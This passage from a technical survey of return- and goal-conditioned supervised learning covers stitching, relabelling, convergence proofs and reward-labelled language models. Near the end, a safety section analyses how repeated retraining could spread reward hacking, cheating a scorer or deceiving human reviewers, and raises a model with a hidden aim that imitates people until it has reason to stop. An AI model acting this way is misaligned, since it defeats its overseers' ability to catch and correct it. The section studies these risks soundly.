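where β_h is one of the policies that produced the data and p(h | s) is the probability that a visit to state s belongs to that policy. At state 3, this average policy heads for 4 half the time and for 5 half the time. It visits each state as often as the original policies do overall, but it connects different pairs. Starting from state 2, it reaches state 4 in half of its attempts.

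A conditioned model trains on pairs of states and targets that occur together in one trajectory. Testing it for stitching requires pairs that only the average policy would connect. Ghugare and colleagues call success on such pairs *combinatorial generalisation*. The usual guarantees for supervised learning don't cover it, because they assume that test examples come from the same distribution as the training examples. Collecting more trajectories from these two policies would not add any examples of going from 2 to 4.

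A network may still succeed on a pair of start state and goal that is absent from its training data. Ghugare and colleagues trained a Decision Transformer ten times on a similar five-state task and tested it on one such pair, going from state 1 to state 4. It succeeded in three runs, in which it had learned to go up from state 1 whatever the goal. In the other seven, it had learned to go right whenever the goal was 4, whatever the state. Both rules fit the training data perfectly. When the researchers changed the data so that the correct action in state 1 depended on the goal, all ten runs failed.

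### A flaw in the maze benchmarks

Such accidents matter for the D4RL mazes, which researchers had used to test stitching. Ghugare and colleagues found that most of the start and goal pairs used for testing already occur together in the training data. The agent's direction in those data also depends largely on its position. For example, it always moves right along the top row of the smallest maze, so a network can often do well there without using the goal. Good scores on these mazes are therefore weak evidence of stitching. The poor AntMaze results described earlier may likewise reflect how rarely the data contain a whole route, rather than an inability to join routes.

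In new datasets for the same mazes, each data-collecting policy travels between random points within its own region, and the regions overlap only slightly. At test time, the start and the goal lie in different regions. Both the Decision Transformer and the plain RvS network struggled on these pairs. Training the Decision Transformer on ten million steps instead of one million barely improved its success rate, and adding layers made no difference.

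### Borrowing goals from other trajectories

Since the trouble is missing pairs, Ghugare and colleagues add such pairs to the training data. Their method, *temporal data augmentation*, starts by sorting all recorded states into groups of similar states. During training, it changes half of the examples as follows:

1. Take an ordinary example, consisting of a state s, an action a and a goal g from later in the same trajectory.
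2. Pick a random state w from the same group as g. It may belong to a different trajectory.
3. Pick a state that comes after w in w's own trajectory, and use it as the new goal.
4. Train the network to output a for the state s and the new goal.

With the two trips, an example that leads from A to B can be given the goal C from the other trip. The network then learns to step from A towards B when its goal is C.

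This augmentation raised the success rates of both RvS and the Decision Transformer on five of the six mazes. With image inputs, it improved RvS on all four tasks and the Decision Transformer on three. One of those four tasks used a return as the target. The agent could collect two keys for a reward of 1 each, and the experimenters asked for a return of 2, although every recorded trajectory had collected only one key. The largest improvement across all ten environments was a factor of about 2.5.

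The method relies on a measure of similarity between states. Two nearby points on opposite sides of a wall can land in the same group, and the augmentation then joins routes that don't connect. Grouping the mazes' states by position alone, without the robot's joint angles and speeds, improved the results further, but someone has to know that position is what matters. Each changed example also contains only one join. Ghugare and colleagues prove that, if nearby states are about equally easy to reach, the new goals approximately match those of an agent that switches once from one recorded policy to another. A goal that takes several switches to reach may still be missing from the training pairs.

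### Giving connected states similar codes

A network could also handle an unseen pair without extra examples if it treated a distant goal like a nearer one on the way. At A, the right action is the same for goals B and C. If the network represents B and C similarly, it can apply what it learned about reaching B to reaching C.

Lawson, Hugessen and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Predictive Representations for Combinatorial Generalization in Behavioral Cloning*, train such codes alongside the policy with a method called BYOL-γ. An encoder φ turns each state into a list of numbers, and the policy receives the codes of the current state and the goal. Another network, ψ, has to predict the code of a later state in the same trajectory. The simplest version of the loss is

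$$\mathbb{E}\left[f\big(\psi(\phi(s_t)),\, \bar\phi(s_{t+k})\big)\right]$$

where f measures the error of the prediction and the bar means that this copy of the encoder stays fixed during the update. The number of steps ahead, k, is random and follows a geometric distribution, so it is usually small but occasionally large. The full version also gives ψ the action and predicts the earlier state's code from the later one. Training adds this loss to the usual imitation loss.

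No trajectory links A directly to C, but both share a trajectory with B. The same encoder produces the codes for both trajectories, so states on either side of the join, such as A and C, can get similar codes. A rival method based on contrastive learning makes codes from the same trajectory similar and pushes the others apart. Lawson and colleagues point out that this separates states such as A and C, which never occur in the same trajectory even though one leads to the other.

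They used OGBench, a newer benchmark whose datasets for these mazes contain only short trajectories, covering at most four cells. The test goals are further away. The table shows success rates for goal-conditioned cloning on its own, with BYOL-γ, and with codes learned by TD learning.

| Task | Plain cloning | With BYOL-γ | With TD-based codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot, medium maze | 45% | 58% | 64% |
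| Four-legged robot, large maze | 3% | 19% | 23% |
| Humanoid, medium maze | 29% | 51% | 42% |
| Humanoid, large maze | 6% | 13% | 11% |
| Four-legged robot moving a ball | 24% | 25% | 22% |
| Average of three image-based tasks | 34% | 37% | 31% |
| Average of all eight tasks | 26% | 35% | 32% |

Better codes clearly help in the mazes, and TD learning isn't needed to get them. Predicting far enough ahead matters more. A basic version that predicts only the next state averaged 26%, no better than plain cloning, and the contrastive method averaged 27%. The comparison somewhat favours the methods with extra losses, because the experimenters tried four weights for each extra loss in each environment and reported the best result.

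Two value-based methods built on implicit Q-learning averaged 16% and 8%, below plain cloning. Dynamic programming can in principle join these trajectories, but errors in the learned values seem to have lowered the methods' scores more than stitching raised them.

Success with BYOL-γ falls as the goal gets further away, though more slowly than with the other methods. In the largest maze, where a route may require joining parts of about eight trajectories, no method reached the most distant goals.

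### Whether stitching needs temporal-difference learning

The map example makes stitching look easier for dynamic programming than it usually is, because both trips pass through exactly the same town. *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?* (Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues, 2025) compares an ant on a sheet of paper, which often crosses its own path, with a fly in a room, which almost never returns to exactly the same point. Trajectories rarely meet in a task with many dimensions, so even TD learning depends on the network giving similar values to similar states. A *Monte Carlo* method, which trains on the outcomes that followed instead of on its own later estimates, might benefit from this too.

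They tested this in a grid where an agent picks up boxes and carries them to set positions. A single grid can have many arrangements of boxes, but the experimenters can tell exactly which ones the agent has seen. Two versions test different kinds of joining:

- In *Quarters*, each training task moves the boxes from one quarter of the board to an adjacent quarter. The test task moves them to the diagonally opposite quarter. The agent could do this by joining two familiar moves at an arrangement that occurs in both.
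- In *Few-to-Many*, some boxes are already in place at the start of every training task, but none are at test time. No training task starts from that situation, so no pair of recorded routes meets at a shared point. The agent has to generalise instead.

In Quarters with one box, the TD method DQN was almost perfect in both training and testing, while the two Monte Carlo methods did much worse on the test task than on the training tasks. DQN's advantage shrank with more boxes, and with four boxes its success rate on the test task was 0%. Agents often carried one box towards the final quarter before the others had reached the intermediate quarter. This left the boxes spread over the board in an arrangement that never occurred in training.

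In Few-to-Many, where one of three boxes started in place, most methods stitched well, including Monte Carlo ones. The TD version of DQN performed almost as well in testing as in training. The Monte Carlo version did poorly, probably because it explored too little. A larger network narrowed the gap between training and testing for both kinds of method, and Bortkiewicz and colleagues conclude that network size matters more than the choice between TD and Monte Carlo learning.

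They also tried building a rule about joining, the triangle inequality, into the network. Under this rule, the distance from A to C can't exceed the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. The change lowered the success rate. They suspect the design was unnecessarily complicated for a grid where every route is equally long in both directions.

Bortkiewicz and colleagues' finding on network size doesn't show that a larger imitation model would learn to stitch, although it seems to contradict Ghugare and colleagues, who saw no benefit from adding layers. Bortkiewicz and colleagues trained critics, which estimate how likely an action is to lead to a goal, and their agents collected 500 million steps of new experience while learning. The Decision Transformer in the earlier experiment learned only to imitate actions from a fixed dataset. A Monte Carlo critic also learns by comparing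 goals the agent reached with others it didn't, and imitation involves no such comparison.

### Generating goals several joins away

*Imagining Goals with Geometric Horizon Models for Policy Generalization* (Lawson, Sreenivas and colleagues, 2026) presents the most recent fix, TD-Aug. It again adds training pairs, but generates goals instead of borrowing recorded ones. Its *geometric horizon model* takes a state and an action and produces a state that the agent might reach later, without simulating the steps in between. The number of steps ahead is again drawn from a geometric distribution.

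For the average policy β, the correct distribution M of these future states satisfies

$$M(\cdot \mid s, a) = (1 - \gamma)\, P(\cdot \mid s, a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\left[M(\cdot \mid s', a')\right]$$

where P is the distribution of the next state, s′ is that next state and a′ is the action the average policy takes there. With probability 1 − γ, the output should be the next state. Otherwise it should be one of the states reachable from there. Training uses the model's own output at s′ to supply those states, so information about what is reachable passes backwards, much as values do in Q-learning.

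In the example of the two trips, the model learns from one trip that C is reachable from B. The other trip contains a step into B, so the model learns that C is also reachable from the state before B, and eventually from A. It can then generate C as a goal for the recorded action at A. The method isn't limited to a single join and needs no rule for grouping similar states. The policy still learns by plain imitation, on a mixture of real and generated goals.

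Passing information back one step at a time becomes harder over long distances. If γ is 0.99, only 1% of the training signal comes directly from recorded next states, and the rest depends on the model's own output. Lawson and colleagues therefore also train the model on real states from later in the same trajectory, and use its own output only from a later state onwards. This gives the model more real data, and information passes back through fewer steps. But the model becomes less accurate about the average policy, because each stretch of real data comes from one of the original policies.

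These are the average success rates on OGBench tasks:

| Tasks | Cloning with recorded goals | Cloning with generated goals |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 31% | 79% |
| Image-based | 29% | 56% |
| Object manipulation | 13% | 52% |

The gains are much larger than those from BYOL-γ, although the baselines differ between the two papers, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

Lawson and colleagues report that TD learning is crucial for the model that generates the goals. A model trained only on real later states learns which states follow within one trajectory, so its goals repeat the pairs already in the data. The Quarters test by Bortkiewicz and colleagues agrees with this, even though the two papers seem to reach opposite conclusions. When the agent had to join two recorded routes at a shared point, TD learning did better, at least with few boxes. The Monte Carlo methods did about as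 well when the task required generalisation instead. The success of BYOL-γ without TD learning is harder to reconcile with these results. It is possibly because codes only have to be similar for connected states, whereas a generator has to produce a specific state that the agent can reach.

Even perfect generated goals would not make the policy choose the best route. If every training goal came from an exact model, the cloned policy would approach

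$$\pi(a \mid s, g) = \beta(a \mid s)\,\frac{M(g \mid s, a)}{M(g \mid s)}$$

where M(g | s) is the average of M(g | s, a) over the actions of β. This is the same reweighting as for ordinary goal conditioning, except that M now includes routes that switch between trajectories. The policy can aim for goals that no single trajectory reached, but an action that is rare in the data can still remain unlikely even when it leads to the goal most reliably.

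## Retraining on the model's own trajectories

A conditioned policy seldom takes a good action that is rare in its training data, but it takes that action more often than the behaviour policy did. So a developer can run the new policy, label its trajectories with what they achieved, train on them, and repeat. The question is whether enough rounds produce a policy that achieves its target.

In the earlier one-decision task, the good action succeeds 80% of the time, the other action succeeds 20% of the time, and the behaviour policy chooses the good action 10% of the time. Each round of success conditioning multiplies the odds of choosing the good action by four.

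| Rounds | Good action chosen | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 26% |
| 1 | 31% | 38.5% |
| 2 | 64% | 58.4% |
| 3 | 88% | 72.6% |
| 4 | 97% | 78.0% |

Four rounds of retraining close 96% of the gap between the behaviour policy and the best policy. Retraining still works when the good action is rarer, but it takes more rounds. If the behaviour policy chose that action 0.1% of the time, the retrained policy would choose it more than half the time after five rounds.

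The gain depends on new trajectories, because training again on the original data would give 31% every time. New trajectories also reduce the effect of luck. In the gambling task described earlier, repeatedly requesting a return of 1 and retraining on the results raises the safe action's share from 67% to 80%, then 89%, then 94%.

### Convergence with one definition of success

Russo left open whether repeated success conditioning reaches the best policy. Brun and Sun prove that it does, as long as the first policy sometimes took the necessary actions. Each round multiplies an action's probability by Q_k(s, a), its expected return under the current policy π_k, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Starting from the policy π_0, k rounds give

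$$\pi_k(a \mid s) \propto \pi_0(a \mid s)\prod_{j=0}^{k-1} Q_j(s,a)$$

In the proof, the values never fall from one round to the next and can't exceed the best achievable values, so they must converge to a limit. If one action in a state stayed 10% more valuable than another, each round would multiply the odds of choosing it over the other by about 1.1, and the other action's probability would fall towards zero. In the limit, the value of each state therefore equals the value of its best available action. This equation also defines optimal values in dynamic programming, and under Brun and Sun's assumptions it has only one solution, so the limit must be optimal.

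Repeated retraining can thus correct a weakness of single-round conditioning, in which an action's estimated value depends on the behaviour policy's later choices. Suppose going right wins half the time, while going left leads to a second decision where one option always wins and the other always loses. The behaviour policy goes left half the time, and after going left it picks the winning option only 10% of the time.

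| Rounds | Goes left | Picks the winning option there | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10% | 30% |
| 1 | 17% | 100% | 58% |
| 2 | 29% | 100% | 64% |
| 3 | 44% | 100% | 72% |
| 4 | 62% | 100% | 81% |
| 5 | 76% | 100% | 88% |

The first round makes the policy less likely to go left, because the left-hand trajectories usually ended in a loss. But it also corrects the second decision, so going left then always wins, and every later round makes the policy more likely to go left.

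The theorem covers tasks with finitely many states and actions, where every policy has finite values that are the unique solution to the Bellman equations. The first policy must also have some chance of success from every non-terminal state. Most importantly, the update must use exact Q-values. In the 20-step task where the behaviour policy picks each right action half the time, one round with exact Q-values would give a perfect policy, but 10,000 sampled trajectories would probably include no successes to imitate.

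For tasks with a single decision, Brun and Sun show that the policy comes within ε of the best success rate after at most

$$\frac{1}{\log E}\,\log\frac{1-D}{D\,\varepsilon}$$

rounds, rounded up. D is the initial probability of the best action, and E is the ratio between the best and second-best success rates. In the 10% example, the formula gives five rounds for an ε of 0.01, and the policy does need five. With Russo's two slot machines, E is only 1.02. The policy needs 110 rounds to choose the better machine 90% of the time.

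The guarantee for longer tasks is far weaker. If rewards are discounted by a factor of γ per step, the number of rounds needed to bring the shortfall below ε grows at most in proportion to (1/ε)^p, where p depends on the task. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the best action in every state is worth at least 0.5 under the first policy, on a scale from 0 to 1. Brun and Sun's formula then gives a p of about 98, so guaranteeing a shortfall below 0.1 would take more than 10^97 rounds. Ordinary dynamic programming needs a number of rounds proportional to log(1/ε). Brun and Sun note that their rates are worst cases and that typical tasks may converge much faster. An earlier proof for reward-weighted regression, an older algorithm with the same update, shows that the shortfall eventually shrinks by a constant factor per round, but not how many rounds pass before that begins.

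The theorem also applies to a fixed return target. If the user always asks for exactly 90, and the state includes the rewards so far, repeated rounds of retraining maximise the probability of earning exactly 90. By this measure, that is as close to target alignment as a random environment allows, but the average return may be poor. For example, given a choice between a sure 10 and a 1% chance of 100, a model that always receives a target of 100 keeps choosing the gamble, because no policy reaches 100 more often.

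### When one model pursues many goals

Goal-conditioned supervised learning repeats a similar cycle, but draws a new goal for the agent to pursue in each episode. Hindsight relabelling then replaces that goal with the states the agent reached. Ghosh and colleagues prove that this training maximises a lower bound on the average chance of reaching the requested goal. Their guarantee is strongest when all the data come from the current policy. For deterministic environments, they also give a guarantee that doesn't require collecting new data.

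But raising a lower bound ensures improvement only if the bound equals the true success rate at the current policy. Otherwise, training can raise the bound while the success rate falls. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that this can happen, and that the chance of reaching a goal can fall in every round.

The earlier example with two goals shows how. Going left reaches goal L 70% of the time and goal R otherwise, and going right does the reverse. An agent that always took the better action for its goal dropped from 70% to 58% after one round of relabelling and imitation. If both goals are equally common, further rounds leave it at 58%, because half of the pooled trajectories go left every time. If L is nine times as common as R, the rarer goal suffers much more:

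| Rounds | Goes left when asked for R | Reaches R when asked | Reaches L when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 70% | 70% |
| 1 | 79% | 38% | 68% |
| 2 | 87% | 35% | 69% |
| 3 | 92% | 33% | 69% |
| Limit | 100% | 30% | 70% |

At the start, 90% of the trajectories are attempts to reach L, and 30% of those end at R by accident. These accidental arrivals at R outnumber deliberate ones by almost four to one, so the model learns to go left when the user asks for R. The next batch of data contains even more trajectories that go left.

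Eysenbach and colleagues found the same pattern in a small navigation task where the agent pursued one goal nine times as often as the other. Even with exact updates, the agent learned a near-optimal route only to the common goal. In a one-step task with three actions and three goals, repeated retraining produced the best policy for one goal but left the policies for the other two worse than at the start.

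They trace the difference between convergence and failure to how the agent collects its data. Relabelling averages the agent's policies for all its goals, which can reduce performance by more than the imitation step improves it. If the agent pursues the same outcome in every episode, there is nothing to average, and exact updates lead to the best policy for that outcome. In the example, an agent that starts by choosing at random and always pursues L goes left 70%, 84% and 93% of the time after one, two and three rounds.

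Convergence therefore depends on training each goal's policy only on trajectories in which the agent was pursuing that goal. Hindsight relabelling deliberately breaks this condition so that trajectories that reach R by accident can be used to train the agent to reach R. Discarding those trajectories would preserve the guarantee, but an agent early in training, which rarely reaches any requested goal, would then have very little to learn from.

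### Dividing out the average

Eysenbach and colleagues propose a correction that keeps the accidental successes. It trains a second network, π_pool, to imitate the pooled data without seeing the goal, and then computes

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s, g) \propto \beta(a \mid s, g) \times \frac{\pi(a \mid s, g)}{\pi_{\text{pool}}(a \mid s)}$$

where g is the goal, π is the usual goal-conditioned network and β(a | s, g) is the policy that the agent followed for that goal. The fraction shows how much more common an action is among trajectories that reached the goal than in the data as a whole. In the example with L and R, the fractions for left and right are in the ratio 7 to 3 when the goal is L, however often the agent pursued each goal. The policy for each goal then improves from its own starting point.

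In a longer task, the fraction still reflects what happens when the average policy makes the later choices. Eysenbach and colleagues add a filter to prove convergence. It keeps a trajectory as an example for the goal it reached only if the policy for that goal would have produced it with nearly the same probability as the policy that did. If the ratio of the two probabilities is within ε of 1, the final shortfall is at most 2γε/(1−γ)². With γ = 0.9 this is 180ε, so the filter has to be very strict for the bound to be useful. Eysenbach and colleagues left the filter out of their main experiments, so their theorem doesn't cover the method they tested there.

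The correction produced a median improvement of only 3% on the benchmark tasks of Ghosh and colleagues. The median improvement was 149% when Eysenbach and colleagues made some actions more common than others, and 62% when they made some goals more common. They suspect that existing benchmarks happen to be easy for plain relabelling because the data are close to uniform. Data from a household robot that fetches cups far more often than fire extinguishers would not be uniform.

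### From deterministic to random environments

The accidents that mislead the model happen only because actions can have unintended results. *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets* (Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, 2022) studies a version of Upside-Down RL in which the command is a goal and a number of steps. It shows that repeated retraining fails to converge to the best policy in a wide class of random environments. The analysis assumes unlimited data and a perfect learner, so a larger network would not help.

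Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues (2025) explain why such methods have nevertheless done well in practice. *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning, Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning* proves that the method converges to an optimal policy in deterministic environments, and shows that it remains nearly optimal in environments that are close enough to deterministic, as many standard robot simulations are.

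The example with L and R shows roughly how close is close enough. The next table keeps L nine times as common as R and varies how often an action has its intended result.

| Action works as intended | Best possible success on R | Success on R after many rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.0% |
| 99% | 99% | 90.1% |
| 95% | 95% | 52.5% |
| 90% | 90% | 10% |

The loss goes to zero as the randomness does, which agrees with the theorem, but it is much larger than the randomness that causes it. When actions fail 1% of the time, the success rate on R ends nearly nine points below the best possible rate. When they fail 10% of the time, the agent ends up going left whatever the user asks for.

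Štrupl and colleagues proved in 2025 that, after any fixed number of rounds, the success rate changes smoothly with the environment's probabilities near a deterministic environment. For an unlimited number of rounds, they needed an extra condition, such as the deterministic task having only one optimal policy. Such conditions are unnecessary if the program mixes a little random choice into every new policy. They also constructed non-deterministic environments where a tiny change in the probabilities makes the success rate jump. Near such an environment, results from a slightly inaccurate simulator would be a poor guide to performance in the real environment.

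Their paper also explains why the positive and negative results are consistent. If the program keeps only the trajectory segments that end at the requested goal after the requested number of steps, Bayes' rule gives the same update that Brun and Sun analyse, which converges in random environments too. Convergence can fail when the program also keeps segments that began with a different command.

### Fine-tuning towards a high return

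Zheng and colleagues introduced the online decision transformer in 2022. It begins as an ordinary Decision Transformer trained on a fixed dataset. The method then runs the model with a high target return, labels each new trajectory with the return it actually earned, and continues the supervised training, gradually replacing the old data with new. The training also encourages some randomness in the actions so that the model keeps trying different ones.

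If the first dataset is poor, an expert-level target is far above any return the model can achieve. Yan, Schwing and Wang (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning Gradients as Vitamin for Online Finetuning Decision Transformers*, argue that retraining then helps little, because the new trajectories have low returns and so contain no examples of how to earn a high one. They also argue that the network learns how the action changes with the return, whereas making small improvements requires knowing how the return changes with the action.

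Yan and colleagues demonstrate this with a one-step task where the agent picks a number a between −1 and 1. The reward is (a + 1)² for a up to 0, and 1 − 2a above it, so the best choice is 0, with a reward of 1. The data contain only actions near −1, which earn about 0, and actions near 1, which earn about −1. Overall, lower actions earn higher returns in these data. A network that continues this trend when asked for a return of 1 will stay near −1. A critic can instead learn that the reward rises as the action moves inward from either end. In their experiment, the online decision transformer never found the peak, while a standard value-based method found it quickly.

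They also offer a proof based on Brandfonbrener and colleagues' bound, which allows a shortfall that grows with 1/α, where α is the return coverage. For targets beyond the best recorded return, they show that 1/α probably grows at least as fast as the target raised to the power 1.5, and they conclude that a higher target must lower the actual return. This doesn't follow for any particular task, because a looser bound allows a larger shortfall but doesn't cause one, so the experiments are better evidence.

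Yan and colleagues fix the method by using TD3, the value-based algorithm mentioned earlier, to add a critic's estimate to the training loss. The table shows average scores over five training runs on four simulated robots, before and after fine-tuning.

| First dataset | Online decision transformer: before | After | With TD3 added: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 54.5 | 75.9 | 66.5 | 99.0 |
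| Medium-replay | 45.2 | 71.9 | 48.8 | 99.9 |
| Random | 10.0 | 17.6 | 10.1 | 66.3 |

The results on random data are the clearest because both versions start from the same score. On that data, retraining by imitation alone added less than 8 points, while adding the critic's estimate raised the score by 56. On better data, imitation alone added more than 20 points, so repetition helps somewhat when the first policy is already competent. Raising the target gradually didn't solve the problem in these tests.

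Imitation contributed little to the improved scores on these robots. When Yan and colleagues fine-tuned the transformer with TD3 alone, it averaged 87.6 over all twelve datasets, compared with 88.4 when they added imitation. Imitation mattered more for a robotic hand, where performance often collapsed during fine-tuning with TD3 alone but kept improving with both.

All these scores measure how high a return the model reaches. The critic's term in the loss favours actions with a high estimated return regardless of the target, so it could make the model worse at hitting a modest target. The same is true of the methods discussed earlier that train a transformer to prefer high-value actions.

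### Learning from missed goals

Relabelling turns every failure into a success at something else, so the model never receives the information that its actions did not reach the requested goal. Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Learning from Success and Failure*, put this information back. Their network estimates the probability that an action will lead to a goal, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. Each trajectory trains the network twice:

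1. For a state the agent later reached, the estimate for the recorded action should be 1.
2. For the goal the agent was pursuing, the estimate should match how close the final state came to that goal. If the agent ended far away, the estimate for its actions goes down.

The second step needs a measure of how close two states are. Straight-line distance can mislead when a wall separates them, so another network learns to predict whether they are typically within a few steps of each other in the agent's own trajectories.

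This amounts to estimating the Q-value of each action for the requested goal, the information that pooling loses. Zhang and colleagues tested it mostly in simple two-dimensional mazes. In a maze with an obstacle, using both steps worked best, while the version without the second step got stuck and the version without the first learned slowly.

Two other tests show what happens over repeated rounds. In one, Zhang and colleagues first trained each agent briefly to go right in every state. Plain goal-conditioned supervised learning never recovered, because its trajectories all went right, relabelling turned them into successes for goals on the right, and the next round reinforced that behaviour. In the other, all the goals lay in one room of a four-room maze for 20,000 episodes, then moved to the diagonally opposite room. Plain relabelling did worst of all the methods, while the new method returned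 to its earlier level.

An agent trained with a method that contrasts its future states with states from other trajectories also recovered from the habit of going right. So recovery may depend on having some training signal that does more than reinforce what the agent already does. But Eysenbach and colleagues found that labelling some states as failures for every goal helped with plenty of data and did harm when data were scarce.

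### Whether repeated rounds stay close to human behaviour

The slow change that makes these methods inefficient may also make them safer. If a developer trains a model on recordings of people doing a task and then asks for a high return, the model should behave like a person who does the task well. If the people in the recordings never knocked over a vase, the model is unlikely to do so, even if the reward ignores vases. The same reasoning applies to cheating the scoring system or deceiving a supervisor. During the first phase of training, the model also learns without acting, so it can't break anything.

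Such a model can't do much better than the people it imitates. Retraining it on its own trajectories could raise this limit, but less and less of the data then comes from people. If a trajectory that breaks a vase earns a high return, it becomes an example for the next round, and after many rounds breaking vases may be normal behaviour. Supporters hope this happens slowly. The model gives a new trick low probability at first, so the trick should remain rare for several rounds, giving people time to notice it and label it as a failure.

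Brun and Sun likewise suggest that slow convergence can be an advantage because it avoids drastic changes. They also note that the policy never takes an action the first policy didn't take. This second protection is weaker than it sounds, because a harmful plan can consist entirely of ordinary actions in an unusual order, and a real network usually gives every action at least a small probability.

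How fast a trick spreads depends on how the developer defines success. Suppose the trick appears in one trajectory in 10,000 and always counts as a success, while other behaviour succeeds half the time. Its share roughly doubles each round, so it becomes the majority after 14 rounds. If success instead means a return in the top 5%, and the trick always achieves that, its share grows 20-fold each round, from 0.01% to 0.2%, 4% and 80%. People would have two or three rounds to notice it.

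One proposed safeguard is to always take half of the training data from people. With the looser definition of success, this stops the trick from spreading, because the human data halve its share in each round and conditioning only doubles it. With the top 5%, the program selects the trajectories that look least like the human data, so mixing those data in has little effect. The trick's share still grows tenfold per round and reaches 100% after four rounds.

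Human labelling has a similar threshold. If other behaviour succeeds half the time, reviewers must catch the trick more than half the time to make it rarer. A trick that works by deceiving the reviewers is the hardest to catch that often.

The model may also not start out close to human behaviour in any useful sense. It may act strangely in situations that the recordings don't cover, or reproduce human behaviour by an inhuman method. If it imitates people by planning three steps ahead, for example, a small change in training might make it plan four steps ahead, and its behaviour might then differ from theirs in ways that are hard to predict. Harmful and harmless behaviour can be almost equally probable under the model, so a small shift could suddenly produce harm. A model that had acquired a hidden aim of its own could imitate people perfectly well until it had a reason to stop. The approach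 also requires people who can demonstrate a safe way of doing the task, and such demonstrations may not exist for a job such as running an automated power grid.

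## Reward labels in language models and robots

Developers have used outcome labels to train language models as well as policies for games and simulated robots. For a language model, they score each passage or answer in the training data, put the score in front of it as a label, and train the model to predict the next token as usual. At run time, they supply the label for the best score, followed by the prompt. The text so far corresponds to the state, the next token to the action, and the score to the return.

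As noted earlier, text generation is deterministic because each token is simply appended. For an answer y to a prompt x, with a label z, the earlier reweighting formula becomes

$$P(y \mid x, z) = \pi_0(y \mid x)\,\frac{P(z \mid x, y)}{P(z \mid x)}$$

where π₀ is the source of the training answers. If the same answer always gets the same label, P(z | x, y) is either 1 or 0. The model then behaves like someone who keeps drawing answers from π₀ until one has the requested label. It achieves the label every time, provided that π₀ sometimes achieves it for that prompt.

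The reward can still depend on chance events outside the text. A user may reply differently to the same message, a search tool may return different results for the same query, and a grader may give the same answer different scores. Suppose 20% of the answers to a question are correct, and a careless grader marks 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones as good. Only 69% of the answers marked good are then correct, so a perfect learner asked for a good answer is right 69% of the time. The same grader would approve 65% of its answers. A second round of training, on fresh answers from the learner marked by the same grader, would raise the share of correct answers to 95%, because careless errors favour no particular wrong answer.

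### Five labels from worst to best

Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *Quark*, combine reward labels with repeated retraining. They start from GPT-2 and a set of prompts that tend to elicit toxic text, and then repeat these steps:

1. Generate a continuation for each prompt and score it with Perspective, Google's toxicity classifier.
2. Sort all the continuations collected so far by score, split them into five equal groups and give each group its own label.
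3. Train the model to predict each continuation from its prompt and label, with a penalty for moving away from the original GPT-2.
4. Use the best label to generate the next batch.

The table compares the result with the original model and with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm related to TRPO. Perplexity measures how poorly a larger language model predicts the text, so a lower value suggests more fluent writing.

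| Model | Prompts with a toxic text among 25 continuations | Perplexity | Distinct word pairs, relative to length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 | 52.0% | 11.3 | 0.85 |
| PPO | 4.4% | 14.3 | 0.80 |
| Quark, best label | 3.5% | 12.5 | 0.80 |

Lu and colleagues also generated text with the other four labels. At every stage of training, toxicity fell steadily from the worst label to the best. This is good evidence of target sensitivity but weaker evidence of target alignment, because each label stands for a rank in a pool that changes every round, not a fixed score.

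In a second experiment, Lu and colleagues trained the model to write positive continuations. The share of positive continuations rose from 50% to 95% on neutral prompts, but from almost zero to only 47% on negative prompts. This looks like the problem of low return coverage. The program sorts the continuations of all prompts together, so few continuations of negative prompts can have earned the top label early in training.

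Training on only the best fifth of the data, as filtered behaviour cloning would, cut the share of prompts with a toxic continuation from 3.5% to 1.4%. But perplexity rose from 12.7 to 21.9, and the measure of distinct word pairs fell from 0.79 to 0.43. Lu and colleagues suspect that the model overfitted to the small set of top examples. The lower-scoring text was useful training data here, as the low-return trajectories may have been for Hopper.

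### Labels from the start of training

Developers normally train a language model on unfiltered internet text first and correct its behaviour later. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) instead added labels to the text used in that first stage. They scored each sentence, or each line of code, and put a "good" or "bad" label in front of it. This worked substantially better than labelling whole documents.

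The models had 124 million parameters and were trained on 3.3 billion tokens. Across 4,096 samples from each model, the average toxicity score was 0.0141 after ordinary training and 0.0011 after training with reward labels, a reduction of 92%. The labels also reduced leaks of personal information and violations of a Python style guide. Training with labels from the start reduced toxicity much more than adding them during later fine-tuning.

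These results come from samples that began with the "good" label. They show that the label produced better text than ordinary training, but they don't measure how closely the model would follow a range of requested scores. With only two labels, a user couldn't request an intermediate score.

Liu, Sferrazza and Abbeel (2023), in *Chain of Hindsight aligns Language Models with Feedback*, put two answers in each training example, labeling the worse one "Bad" and the better one "Good", so the model can learn from the contrast. To stop it from copying the other answer, they hide up to 5% of the earlier tokens during training. At run time, they prompt the model with "Good" only, so their tests don't compare different requested labels.

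Seventy-five human judges compared its output with that of other methods. The next table includes ordinary conditional fine-tuning, which puts one label before one answer.

| Task and rival method | Preferred Chain of Hindsight | Preferred the rival | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, ordinary conditional fine-tuning | 42% | 30% | 28% |
| Summaries, reinforcement learning from human feedback | 45% | 31% | 24% |
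| Dialogue, ordinary conditional fine-tuning | 37% | 22% | 41% |
| Dialogue, reinforcement learning from human feedback | 37% | 23% | 40% |

On automatic measures, reinforcement learning came second to Chain of Hindsight, with ordinary conditional fine-tuning slightly behind. Chain of Hindsight's advantage also depended on model size, and with small models it did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning on good answers.

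### Asking for several attributes at once

SteerLM, which Dong and colleagues introduced in 2023, gives the user finer control. A separate network rates each answer on attributes such as quality, humour and helpfulness, and the language model learns to write answers that match the ratings. In the version that *HelpSteer* (2023) describes, the rating network predicts nine attributes on a scale from 0 to 4. A user could request both high helpfulness and little humour.

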